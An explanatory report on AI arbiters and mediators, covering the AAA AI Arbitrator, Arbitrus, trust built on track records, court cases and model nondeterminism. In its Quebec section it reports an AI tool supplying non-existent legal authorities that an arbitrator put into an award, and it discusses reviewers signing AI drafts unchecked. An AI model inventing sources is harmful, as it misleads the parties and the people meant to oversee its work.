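# AI systems as mediators and arbiters: consistent judgement, track records and trust

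## The proposal to trust one model with many disputes

An AI arbiter decides a dispute, or drafts the decision for a person to approve. An AI mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement, which they can refuse. The start-up Fortuna Arbitration released an AI arbiter called Arbitrus in February 2025. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has run private dispute resolution for a century, now has an AI arbiter that drafts the decision if both sides opt in, and a human arbitrator then revises and signs it, as Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration* explains.

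Supporters of using AI to settle disputes usually point to speed and price. Some also argue that a model's record could help people decide whether to trust it. One model can judge thousands of cases, so people could look at how it decided earlier ones before they let it decide theirs.

### Mediation, arbitration and court judgment

In an invented dispute, a builder adds a storeroom to a bakery and asks for the final payment of $40,000. The bakery's owner refuses to pay because the new roof leaks and the owner thinks the builder laid it badly. The builder blames an extractor fan that another firm fitted through the roof a month later. The contract requires "workmanlike" work and has no clause about later alterations.

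In mediation, a third party helps the two sides reach their own agreement but cannot impose one. The mediator might talk to each side alone, learn that the owner mostly wants a dry storeroom before winter, and suggest that the builder reseal the roof and accept $34,000.

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties agree to be bound by a third party's decision. They usually agree to this long before any dispute, by signing a contract with an arbitration clause. The arbitrator reads the contract, the emails and the roofers' reports, perhaps holds a hearing, and decides whether the owner must pay $40,000, a smaller amount or nothing. American courts rarely reconsider whether the arbitrator decided correctly, so a party with doubts about an arbitrator should raise them before signing. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that an arbitrator's decision must stand if the arbitrator was "even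 arguably" interpreting the contract (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025, *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*).

In court, the builder can sue without the owner's consent, the state supplies the judge, and the loser can appeal. In The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* (February 2026), Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now runs the American Arbitration Association, calls the association basically a private court system. The association handles more than half a million cases a year, most of them between businesses.

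Whether a machine can be an arbitrator depends partly on how arbitration is defined, and the main American statute, the Federal Arbitration Act, does not define it. Szalai (2024), in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes that AI arbitration would be lawful under the Act but inappropriate for some disputes, such as those involving consumers and workers.

### Models, configurations and five kinds of reliability

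These AI systems rest largely on language models, which are programs that developers train on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and then train further to follow instructions. If someone gives a language model the bakery contract, the emails and the roofers' reports and tells it to decide who owes what, it will write a reasoned decision within minutes.

An AI arbiter's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves: the exact model version, the instructions, the sources it consults (only the parties' documents, or past court rulings as well) and the settings. One common setting, temperature, controls how readily the model picks less probable words. Changing any part of the configuration can change the decision, even if the product keeps its name.

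People who call an arbiter "reliable" may mean quite different things by it. The examples in this table, like the bakery, are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | How often one configuration gives the same outcome on the identical case | The builder wins 93 of 100 runs of the bakery file |
| Consistency | Deciding relevantly similar cases by the same standard | In every leaking-roof case, the owner has to prove what caused the leak |
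| Accuracy | How often decisions match an accepted standard of correctness, where one exists | A contract sets 5% interest on late payments, and the arbiter applies 5% |
| Bias | Error that leans the same way on average | Awards to builders come out $3,000 too low on average |
| Noise | Unwanted variation between decisions on the same or equivalent cases | Three arbitrators read the bakery file and award $10,000, $25,000 and $40,000 |

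Repeatability is the simplest part of consistency and the easiest to confuse with the rest. An arbiter that awarded every builder nothing would be perfectly repeatable and free of noise, but badly biased. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare with, and the bakery dispute may not have one. It is a hard case if competent construction lawyers disagree about who should win.

### How parties choose a human arbitrator

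Human arbitrators differ, and the parties know it. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean write that a significant share of the effort and cost of commercial arbitration goes into selecting the tribunal, because different arbitrators can reach different results on the same law and the same facts. Reputations, prior awards and known tendencies all influence who gets onto a shortlist. (The three have positions at Kleros, a dispute-resolution platform that uses crowdsourced jurors, so they have an interest in how this market develops.)

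Very little of this can be checked. Horton (2024) describes arbitration as private and confidential, often with unwritten awards, though McCormack points out that awards in employment cases are reported. In an ordinary commercial dispute, the bakery's lawyer will mostly be asking colleagues what they remember. An arbitrator who has decided sixty cases may have had two about leaking roofs, and the lawyer may hear about only one of them.

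Confidentiality also makes it hard to find out how good arbitrators are as a group. Gandall and colleagues believe that many misapply the law but concede that this is hard to study. Their main figures come from American federal employment, where a policy institute looked at awards that unions had won and government agencies had appealed. The reviewing authority upheld 57% of the sample from George W. Bush's administration and 50% of the one from Barack Obama's. Each sample had 30 awards, and agencies presumably appeal the awards that look weakest, so the percentages don't show how good arbitrators are in general, or how good a particular one on a shortlist is.

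A second problem with using reputation as evidence is that arbitrators need work, and a company that often goes to arbitration can bring them more of it than a small business such as a bakery can. Gandall and colleagues imagine an arbitrator who knows that a regular client will go elsewhere if it keeps losing. They ask whether the arbitrator ever adjusts a result to keep the client, and whether anybody would find out.

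### The argument in four steps

The case for trusting an AI arbiter on its record, as opposed to its price, comes down to this:

1. The same model decides every case.
2. It therefore applies one standard to all of them.
3. Its past outcomes therefore reveal that standard and its quality.
4. A good record therefore justifies trust in the next case.

The proposal is attractive because it would let the parties study their arbiter's past decisions before they sign a contract. Suppose that an institution's 800 human arbitrators have issued 5,000 construction awards between them. Even if the institution published every award, the bakery's owner would learn about the average arbitrator rather than the one who would hear the dispute. If a single model had issued all 5,000, every award would be evidence about the arbiter the owner would get. Perhaps 200 of them concern roofs that a second contractor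 had altered. The builder and the owner could read those before signing, find out how the model treats the question, and either accept its approach or write a different rule into their contract.

Each step in this argument depends on a further condition. The first must refer to the same configuration, because a new version or a new set of instructions may amount to a new arbiter. The second doesn't follow from sameness alone, because a fixed program can still respond to things that shouldn't matter, such as which side's documents come first. The third requires someone who can see the outcomes and tell good ones from bad. The fourth assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, which is least certain in unusual disputes, where a party would most like reassurance.

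### Supporters who prize predictability

Few supporters set out all four steps. One group relies mainly on the second and cares more about whether people can predict each decision than about whether it is right.

Dario Amodei gave an early version of this proposal in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He argues that attempts to make law mechanical have failed because the real world is messy and ordinary code can't apply a phrase like "cruel and unusual punishment". Human judges can, he says, but often with bias or favouritism. He describes AI as the first technology that can make "broad, fuzzy judgements in a repeatable and mechanical way". Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells AI models, but he makes the claim cautiously. He says he isn't literally proposing to replace judges, and he calls his ideas on the subject somewhat vague.

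Gandall and McLaren show none of that caution in the Arbitrus paper. Gandall is the chief executive of Fortuna Arbitration and McLaren its chief technology officer, and in the title they tell the reader to buy the product. They offer predictability first, then efficiency and a low price. They think a party that dislikes a ruling should amend the contract so that the next ruling comes out differently. They also maintain that a robot "physically cannot be partial", since it owns no shares in any business, and that anyone who programmed it to favour companies would leave a trail in the code. This is a fair answer to the worry about arbitrators who want repeat business. It is a weaker answer to bias in the sense used in the table above, because errors can favour companies even if nobody intended it and no line of code specifies it.

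Their case on price is stronger. They estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 for a claim under $75,000, based on 21 hours at $500 an hour. Arbitrus announced that it would charge $5,000 for a commercial claim of that size, according to LegalTech Monitor's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025). For the builder's $40,000 claim, the human arbitrator's fee would be about 26% of the claim and Arbitrus's would be 12.5%, before either side pays a lawyer. Lower fees also make it more likely that small claims get decided at all, and more decisions mean a longer track record.

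Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if some event happens. Somebody has to rule on whether it happened. In Venezuela's presidential election, for example, the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, and more than $6 million depended on which account counted. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (January 2026), Hall proposes fixing the exact model version and instructions when the contract opens, in a form nobody can alter afterwards. Traders who dislike the arrangement can stay away. Hall writes that the model "has to be predictable", not perfect, because traders can then price in its quirks. Hall works with the research lab of the investor a16z, which has invested in the prediction market Kalshi,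 as a16z crypto's *What happens when markets become computers?* mentions.

Adjusting a contract's price for the model's quirks works well for a trader who reads the terms and can walk away, but less well for the bakery's owner, who signed a builder's standard contract and first thought about the arbitration clause when the ceiling leaked.

McCormack's position is milder. She argues that law should be more predictable in most cases, because people could then plan around it and would have fewer disputes, but that courts will always face new questions that nobody can settle in advance. In the American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration’s Future* (December 2025), she adds that developers can build an AI system that outsiders can audit, which is impossible with a human mind. The association charges fees for its services and offers its own AI arbiter.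 It says it monitors the system's outcomes against those of experienced human arbitrators. This is the beginning of a track record, but the association is keeping the record for a system it sells.

### Supporters who expect a record to earn trust

The third and fourth steps are clearest in an interview that the Arbitrus founders gave in launch week, Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*. They said that once the system "issues a bunch of rulings", it should be much easier to convince litigants that it is better than the American Arbitration Association or a court. They also asserted that, given the same 100 cases, Arbitrus would decide a much higher percentage accurately than human arbitrators would. The main test in their paper used 100 hypothetical cases and found no invented material, no incomplete answers and two poorly grounded sources. These are counts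 of defects in the written opinions, so they don't establish that the right party won or that a human would have done worse.

Others would start small. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat suggests that courts try AI decisions in minor cases, with everyone's consent, to learn what the technology can do, and he volunteers his own traffic ticket. Hall likewise wants to begin with low-stakes contracts "to build a track record". People reason this way about mediation too. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* (May 2025) reports that a model's suggested figure came within 10% of the real settlement in all twelve settled disputes it describes, but only after the article's author had carefully refined the prompts. If the author refined them on those same twelve disputes, the result overstates the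 model's accuracy.

The fullest design is in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt and three colleagues published in April 2026 through Forethought, a donor-funded non-profit that researches the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Forethought has no arbitration product to sell, but it does want such tools to exist. In its series overview, *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, it hopes to encourage people to build them and calls the designs "just early sketches". The paper starts from the premise that the risk of expensive arbitration prevents many deals that people could make if disputes were cheap to resolve.

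In the sketch, parties opt in through a standard clause that sends any dispute to neutral AI adjudicators "with a well-deserved reputation for fairness". In the bakery's case, the system would read the contract before work starts, have both sides confirm its interpretation, and perhaps suggest a clearer term about later alterations. A public database of precedents would help them predict how a dispute would end. After the roof leaks, the system would collect the documents and messages, interview each side and take further evidence. It would then consider the matter from several standpoints, including legal precedent, ordinary morality and each party's own view, and simulate a debate between them where they conflict. It would explain its decision in detail and, if the parties had put the $40,000 in escrow at the start, pay it out. Either side could pay a small fee for an automated review with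 new evidence, or a larger one for a review by human auditors, and the courts would remain a last resort. Auditors would also check a sample of all decisions.

So the reputation in this design rests on explanations, audits and appeals as well as outcomes. The added safeguards make it sturdier than in the four-step argument, but also more expensive.

Forethought acknowledges that AI systems may not have good enough judgement for high-stakes cases. They also don't yet have a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the physical world. Most of the bakery dispute is about evidence of this kind: two sets of photographs and two roofers' accounts of the same hole. The full version would need a degree of verifiable neutrality that Forethought considers unattainable today. People would have to trust even a neutral system before letting it make binding decisions with meaningful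 stakes, and either courts would have to recognise its decisions or a self-enforcing contract would have to carry them out.

One of the first projects Forethought proposes is a pilot that runs in parallel with ordinary arbitration. The AI system would get all the relevant information and reach its own conclusion, but the human arbitrator's award would still decide the dispute. The pilot could build up a record of how often the system agreed with human arbitrators before anyone had to rely on the system. Anyone reading that record would still have to decide which of the two was wrong in each disagreement.

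## How AI-run arbitration works and who answers for the award

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator to users on 3 November 2025. The system handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties have to agree to use it. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) describes it as the first tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards.

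The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards from its own caseload and refined it with expert-labelled examples. QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, helped build it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026). Svetlana Gitman of the association told a Mayer Brown webinar that the system "is designed to replicate a human judgment". If the association's arbitrators have tended to favour builders on some question, the system may have learned to do the same, perhaps more uniformly than they did.

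### A case from filing to signature

Suppose that the builder and the bakery's owner both choose the AI Arbitrator. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the case would go like this:

1. The builder files a short account of the dispute online, asks for $40,000 and pays $2,500. This covers both the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay.
2. The owner has 10 business days to accept the AI-led process and respond briefly. If the owner refuses it, the association refunds the builder, and a contract that calls for the association's arbitration sends the case to its ordinary procedure.
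3. The builder has 10 business days to submit arguments, evidence and legal authority. The owner then has 10 to answer, and the builder another 10 to reply. Neither the system nor the human arbitrator may consider anything else.
4. The system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them.
5. The system selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster. A party can object, for instance because of bias.
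6. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and then signs it. The deadline is five business days after the parties' comments.

According to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, the system first lists the key issues, and the human arbitrator edits the list. The system then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis before the system drafts anything. This lets the arbitrator redirect the system early, when a mistake is easier to fix. The parties never see the analyses or the draft.

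In the bakery case, the builder could use the check in step 4 to point out a factual error, such as a summary that left out that another firm cut through the roof a month after the builder finished. The check wouldn't catch a questionable judgement, such as a draft that makes the builder prove the roof was sound when the contract has no term on who has to prove what. The parties would first learn of that judgement from the signed award. By then they could only ask the arbitrator to correct clerical or arithmetical errors, because the rules don't let the arbitrator reconsider the decision.

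The bakery dispute probably doesn't belong on this platform. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, from October 2025, describes the first suitable cases as ones without live witnesses or complex factual issues. The bakery's two roofers disagree about what caused a hole, and an arbitrator might want to question them both. If the owner also wanted to bring in the firm that fitted the fan, there would be three parties, and the association could move the case elsewhere.

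The price is attractive, though. The builder's $2,500 fee is about 6% of the claim, half of what Arbitrus announced it would charge, and less than a quarter of what the Arbitrus founders estimate a human arbitrator would cost. A counterclaim by the owner for water damage would cost another $2,500.

### What the association has published about results

Early in 2026, the AI Arbitrator had one case. The association's product page now advertises cost savings of 35–45% and 20–25% faster resolution, but it doesn't include the number of cases or any measure of the quality of the awards.

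Even the evidence for the savings is thin. The association already gave the 20–25% figure and a saving of "35% or greater" in its questions and answers of 13 October 2025, three weeks before the launch, and attributed both to early testing. Akin Gump also reports the association's projection that a typical small case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a bigger improvement than the testing found. The deadlines in the rules add up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, not counting the time for the parties' comments. Unless the projection is in business days, parties would have to file well before their deadlines to meet it.

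To judge the quality of the awards, it would help to know how often the human arbitrator changed who won or the amount, and how often a losing party went to court. It would also help to see the association's comparison with experienced human arbitrators, which the product page doesn't include. Akin Gump's lawyers wrote in February 2026 that they would issue another briefing once there was more reliable data on how people perceived the quality of the awards.

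The American Arbitration Association nevertheless expects to expand its AI arbitrator to other industries and larger claims, and later to disputes with more than two parties, according to its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that consumer and employment law may follow.

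### Arbitrus and the missing signature

Fortuna Arbitration offered Arbitrus as a full replacement for the human arbitrator. The parties would agree in their contract to be bound by the system's ruling. The system would write a reasoned opinion with sources, and nobody would revise it before it took effect.

This makes Arbitrus the purer test of the four-step argument, since the software alone would make each ruling. But the founders' case at the launch didn't include a record of rulings in real disputes, which their argument depends on.

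Arbitrus also carries more legal risk. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that an award may not be enforceable under the Federal Arbitration Act if no human signs off on it. Congress passed the Act in 1925 and, as Schmitz says, wasn't thinking about robots. She also sees an argument for enforcement, because the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and these parties would have agreed to a machine.

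### A record that belongs to a pair

The human signature lowers the legal risk but makes the system's track record harder to interpret. Suppose one system writes 100 drafts and reaches the wrong result in 20, and a careful arbitrator fixes 15 of those. A second system also writes 100 drafts but reaches the wrong result in only six, and a less attentive arbitrator fixes one. In both cases 95 of the signed awards are right, although the first system makes more than three times as many errors and would do much worse with the second arbitrator.

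A good record of signed awards is therefore evidence about the system and the people who review its drafts, taken together. The AI Arbitrator's product page shows nine arbitrators, and a party who reads past awards before signing a contract won't know which of them will review the draft.

To separate the system's contribution from the arbitrator's, someone would have to compare each draft with the signed award and find out why the arbitrator made any changes. The association is well placed to do this, but outsiders aren't, because the parties don't see the drafts and the rules keep all case materials confidential. Publishing even a yearly count of changed outcomes would help a lot, though a low count could mean either that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators weren't checking them carefully.

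The American Arbitration Association has reasons to expect real review from its human arbitrators. It trains them to oversee the system, puts their names on the awards and involves them before there is a draft they might defer to. *The AAA AI Arbitrator* (June 2026), the association's paper, calls the human role central to the process.

The fee, however, discourages arbitrators from checking a draft closely. At the Arbitrus founders' rate of $500 an hour, $2,500 covers five hours of work, while the founders allowed 21 for a human working alone. Part of the fee also goes to the association. Reviewing a good draft should take much less time than writing one, so five hours may be plenty for an easy case. But an arbitrator who suspects that a draft is wrong and has to work through the evidence again would soon be working unpaid.

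Direct evidence on how arbitrators treat AI drafts is scarce, but there is more on lawyers and others who file papers in court. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about material that AI invented had nearly 2,000 entries by late August 2026, according to *California lawmakers have days to decide* in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery. Some entries involve AI use that nobody confirmed. The database shows that people put their names to AI-written text without checking it, even when they risk a penalty, but not how often, because nobody counts the documents that people checked properly. It also covers the easiest kind of error to find, since anyone can look up a citation. A draft that cites real cases but weighs them badly is much harder to catch.

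### The Quebec award with invented authorities

One arbitrator's award ended up in court for this reason. ARIHQ, a Quebec body, represents privately run homes that care for adults. One home wanted about C$1,225,000 in back payments from the public health authority. Their agreement required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days, but ARIHQ gave notice nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim because it was too late.

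ARIHQ and the home asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They argued first that Quebec law gives people three years to sue and that a contract can't shorten this period. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected that argument in April 2026. As Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains, an application to annul isn't an appeal, so the court couldn't correct the arbitrator even if he had misunderstood the law on time limits.

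Their second argument succeeded. Every citation in the arbitrator's legal analysis, except those the parties had supplied, either didn't exist or belonged to an unrelated decision. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had probably relied on AI and had given up part of the job of deciding.

The judge reasoned that parties who choose a particular arbitrator are entitled to have that person decide, and that written reasons show them the arbitrator has really thought about their arguments. An arbitrator who delegates the analysis therefore breaks the procedure the parties agreed to. A minor irregularity wouldn't justify annulling an award, but here the invented cases were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably think the arbitrator might have reconsidered after looking them up. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the judge annulled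 the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

Mayer Brown knows of no earlier publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning (*Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, 2026). The judge didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI, and accepted that it can legitimately help legal professionals with some of their work. But the court expects more care from people who decide cases than from the lawyers who argue them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, because a decision is legitimate only if the reasons for it are the decider's own. Quebec's courts later took a similar position on their own judges, jointly issuing guidelines in September 2026 that restrict judges' use of generative AI (The Canadian Press, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026).

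The case is of limited use to people who worry about AI errors, for two reasons. First, the dismissed claim may have deserved dismissal. It missed a 90-day deadline by nearly three years, and the new arbitrator could reach the same result with real authorities. Second, the judge was protecting the parties' right to a decision by the person they chose, whether or not that person decides correctly.

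The other is that the court could act because the errors were so crude. If the AI tool had cited real cases and drawn a poor conclusion from them, ARIHQ might never have suspected anything. If ARIHQ had complained about the conclusion, the complaint would have failed for the same reason as its first argument.

The case proves only that a signature can be worthless as a check, not that human review is worthless in general. The AI Arbitrator has safeguards that this arbitrator apparently lacked, including a second look by a person who knows that a machine wrote the draft.

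### LaPaglia v. Valve

The American case on this question ended without an answer. James LaPaglia, a consumer and small developer on Steam, brought a competition claim against Valve, which owns the game store. The American Arbitration Association administered the case in its ordinary way, with a human arbitrator. On 7 January 2025, 15 days after the last briefs, a period that included Christmas, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour.

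LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to cancel the award, arguing that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), the petition's evidence included statements in the award that nobody had made in the case. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had benefited from "horror elements", which the petition called untrue of a children's platform. A clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer had also asked ChatGPT whether a human wrote the Roblox paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that the style suggested AI. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* mentions two further allegations, that the arbitrator had previously talked about using ChatGPT for writing and that he wanted to finish the award before a trip.

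LaPaglia's legal argument resembled the one that later succeeded in Quebec. The contract called for "a neutral arbitrator" who would give written reasons for the decision, and LaPaglia took this to mean a human. American courts have cancelled awards when someone other than the appointed arbitrator decided the case. In one case the petition cited, an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel, and the court couldn't tell how much this person had influenced the other members.

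Valve replied that there was no proof of AI use beyond the clerk's question to ChatGPT. It added that another arbitrator had recently penalised the lawyer who had represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for filing citations that AI had made up. It also said the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that didn't contain it.

Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition in December 2025 without ruling on any of this. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear such a case. The petitioner needs a separate basis, and the court can't look to the original dispute for one. The usual basis is a disagreement between citizens of different states over more than $75,000, and LaPaglia's wasn't large enough.

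LaPaglia's evidence was much weaker than ARIHQ's. ChatGPT can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a paragraph, and human arbitrators also put stray facts into awards. The Roblox passage is suspicious, but it supports a complaint that the arbitrator used evidence from outside the case at least as well as a complaint about AI. A court that reached the question would first have had to decide what happened, with almost no evidence beyond the arbitrator's text.

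### What a losing party can do

An American court probably wouldn't have treated the Quebec award the same way. Law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that courts can cancel an award only if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, and generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation "would be enough".

An owner who loses to the builder under the AI-led rules is in an even harder position. The owner agreed to let AI draft the award, so can't object to that. The remaining complaint would be that the human arbitrator signed without properly reviewing the draft. To prove it, the owner would want to question the arbitrator and compare the draft with the award. But by using the rules, the parties promise not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff as witnesses. The owner can ask for documents, but the association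 decides which are confidential.

The owner can't sue for damages either. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the parties agree that neither the arbitrator nor the association is liable for any act or omission connected with the case. The association protects arbitrators in its ordinary cases too, so the owner hasn't lost a right because of AI. The association states in its questions and answers that the human arbitrator is responsible for "detecting and correcting any deficiencies" before the award goes out, but "responsible" here means that the arbitrator's name is on the award. If the arbitrator overlooks a bad mistake in the draft, the owner bears the cost.

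### Consent and clauses that one side imposes

In the Quebec decision, the court annulled the award because the parties had chosen a person to decide. Arbitration Matters argues that if they had chosen an AI system, the same principle would support the award and leave very little room to challenge it. The parties' agreement both makes AI arbitration legitimate and removes the most promising objection to it, so it matters a great deal how freely they agreed.

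The AI Arbitrator currently does well by this standard. "No one can force you to do it," Gitman told the webinar. The owner can refuse to use it after the claim arrives, when they already know what the dispute is about and how much money is involved.

Horton worries about what he calls forced robot arbitration, in which a company writes an AI arbiter into the standard contract that its customers or workers have to accept. They typically agree by clicking a button, and the company picks the system. A large company with thousands of similar disputes has the time and motive to learn how the system tends to decide, while each customer has one dispute and probably hasn't read the clause. A fixed arbiter with a long record could therefore help the company much more than the customer.

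The Arbitrus founders have a reasonable reply to part of this. A customer with a $900 claim can't afford a lawyer or a human arbitrator, and a cheap decision in two weeks may be the only one they ever get. That is a good reason to offer customers AI arbitration but a weaker reason to require it, because a customer who finds it useful can choose it once the dispute has begun. A company might answer that it can plan its costs around the cheap procedure only if everybody uses it.

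The association's tool could eventually be imposed on parties. A builder might put AI-led arbitration into its standard contract, and Mayer Brown's lawyers wondered in 2025 whether parties would start doing so. Read literally, the current rules would still let the owner decline when a claim arrives. But only the association can interpret the rules, and the version in force on the day of filing governs the case, so an owner who signs now accepts whatever rules apply by then. The move into employment disputes would make this more serious. Lawyers for workers already see employment arbitration as tilted towards employers, Bloomberg Government reports, and legal scholars expect AI to add to that concern.

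### Awards that cross borders

If the builder wins and the owner won't pay, the builder asks a local court to enforce the award. When the loser's assets are in another country, the winner usually relies on the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce awards made abroad unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

The use of AI gives the losing party three possible arguments against enforcing the award. Akin Gump's lawyers identify the first two. The Convention covers awards "made by arbitrators", so the loser could claim that a machine-drafted award doesn't qualify. A court may also refuse to enforce an award that offends its own country's public policy, and what counts as offensive varies from place to place. The third argument, which comes from a Quebec case, is that the arbitration didn't follow the procedure the parties had agreed. The Convention lets a court refuse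 enforcement on that ground, and Wolters Kluwer points out that the rule Judge Sheehan applied closely mirrors this exception. Most courts also want to see a substantial defect or some effect on the outcome.

A human signature helps answer the first argument, and express consent helps answer the third. Neither fully answers the second, because two companies can't waive another country's public policy by agreement. An award from a fully automated system like Arbitrus would be exposed to the first two arguments. Akin Gump advises working out beforehand where an award might need enforcing and checking the law there.

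The European Union's AI Act regulates the systems directly. It classifies AI as "high-risk" if it helps a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts. The category also includes systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", which covers arbitration and mediation. The AI Arbitrator's work fits this description closely. Whether the Act applies to a case depends on the case's connection to Europe, and a dispute over a roof repair between two American businesses would normally have none.

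Most of the duties fall on the system's developer, who must manage risks, use suitable data for training and testing, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and transparency. An institution that uses the system must arrange human oversight, monitor the system's performance, keep logs and report serious incidents. The logs could help anyone assess the system's track record if the institution gave them access.

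Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so parties with European business may need to check which date applies to their case.

### California's rule against delegation

California went further on 30 September 2026 by enacting SB 574, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the law, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text and images (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the case without telling the parties beforehand.

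It isn't clear whether Californians will still be able to use the AI Arbitrator. The law firm Reed Smith thought that an earlier version of Senate Bill 574 would rule it out for arbitrations based in the state (*California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators*, 2026). Legislators later removed some of the strictest wording, including a ban on delegating tasks that could influence a decision, but they kept the words "any part". Just before the final votes, ComplexDiscovery noted that the bill left the tool's status open and set no consequence for an award if an arbitrator broke the rule.

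The association can argue that its arbitrators delegate the drafting but still make the decisions. On its product page, it describes the tool as mainly for analysis and summaries, and insists that only the human arbitrator decides. That argument is harder to maintain under its own rules, in which the parties consent to the AI Arbitrator making "a preliminary decision". A court could easily regard a preliminary decision as part of the decision-making process, and if I were the losing party, I would quote that clause first.

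Federal law may also limit the ban. Horton told Bloomberg Government that a categorical state ban could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, since the Supreme Court doesn't let states interfere with the fundamental attributes of arbitration. The California Senate's judiciary committee took the opposite view of an early version of the bill, reasoning that it governs how arbitrators use AI and leaves people free to arbitrate any dispute.

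The ban's wording also leaves a gap, because it applies to an arbitrator who delegates. With a system like Arbitrus, the parties submit the dispute to the machine themselves, so there is no human arbitrator to delegate anything. Read literally, California's ban may restrict AI products that a person supervises but not unsupervised ones.

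## Does the same model decide the same case the same way?

Suppose the builder and the bakery's owner send their file to an AI arbiter twice, with the same configuration. The first step of the argument for trusting the arbiter's record depends on the assumption that the two decisions would match. They usually would, but most commercial AI services can't guarantee it, and mismatches occur mostly in close cases, which are probably also the hardest for people to settle without an arbitrator.

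### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes an award one word at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software then picks one at random, choosing likelier words more often. Engineers call this sampling. If the model is about to name the winner and gives "builder" 60% and "owner" 40%, the owner will win four runs in ten. Chance can also affect the outcome much earlier. A run that starts by examining the builder's workmanship may reach a different decision from one that starts with the extractor fan.

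At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable word, which should remove chance. Some models no longer offer this setting. OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, says in its documentation that the temperature setting has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) set the temperature to zero for most of their language models but had to leave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 1.0.

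Identical requests can get different answers even at temperature zero, because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab shuffled and added the same eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

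The order of the additions changes because servers process many customers' requests together, in batches, and use different calculation routines for small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a server given exactly the same batch would produce the same output, but a customer can't control who else is using the server. The resulting differences are tiny and mostly harmless. But when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is more probable, and the choice of word then affects the rest of the text. How busy the server is could therefore, in principle, change whether the bakery's owner wins or loses.

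### What full determinism would take

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as deterministic if, with the model, hardware and software fixed, two requests with the same text and random seed always produce the same numbers, down to the last bit. The seed is the number from which the software generates its random picks. The results must match however the server groups requests, splits up a long document or reuses stored work from an earlier request. The definition doesn't require a temperature of zero, so an arbiter could sample at random and still be deterministic if the institution recorded the seed.

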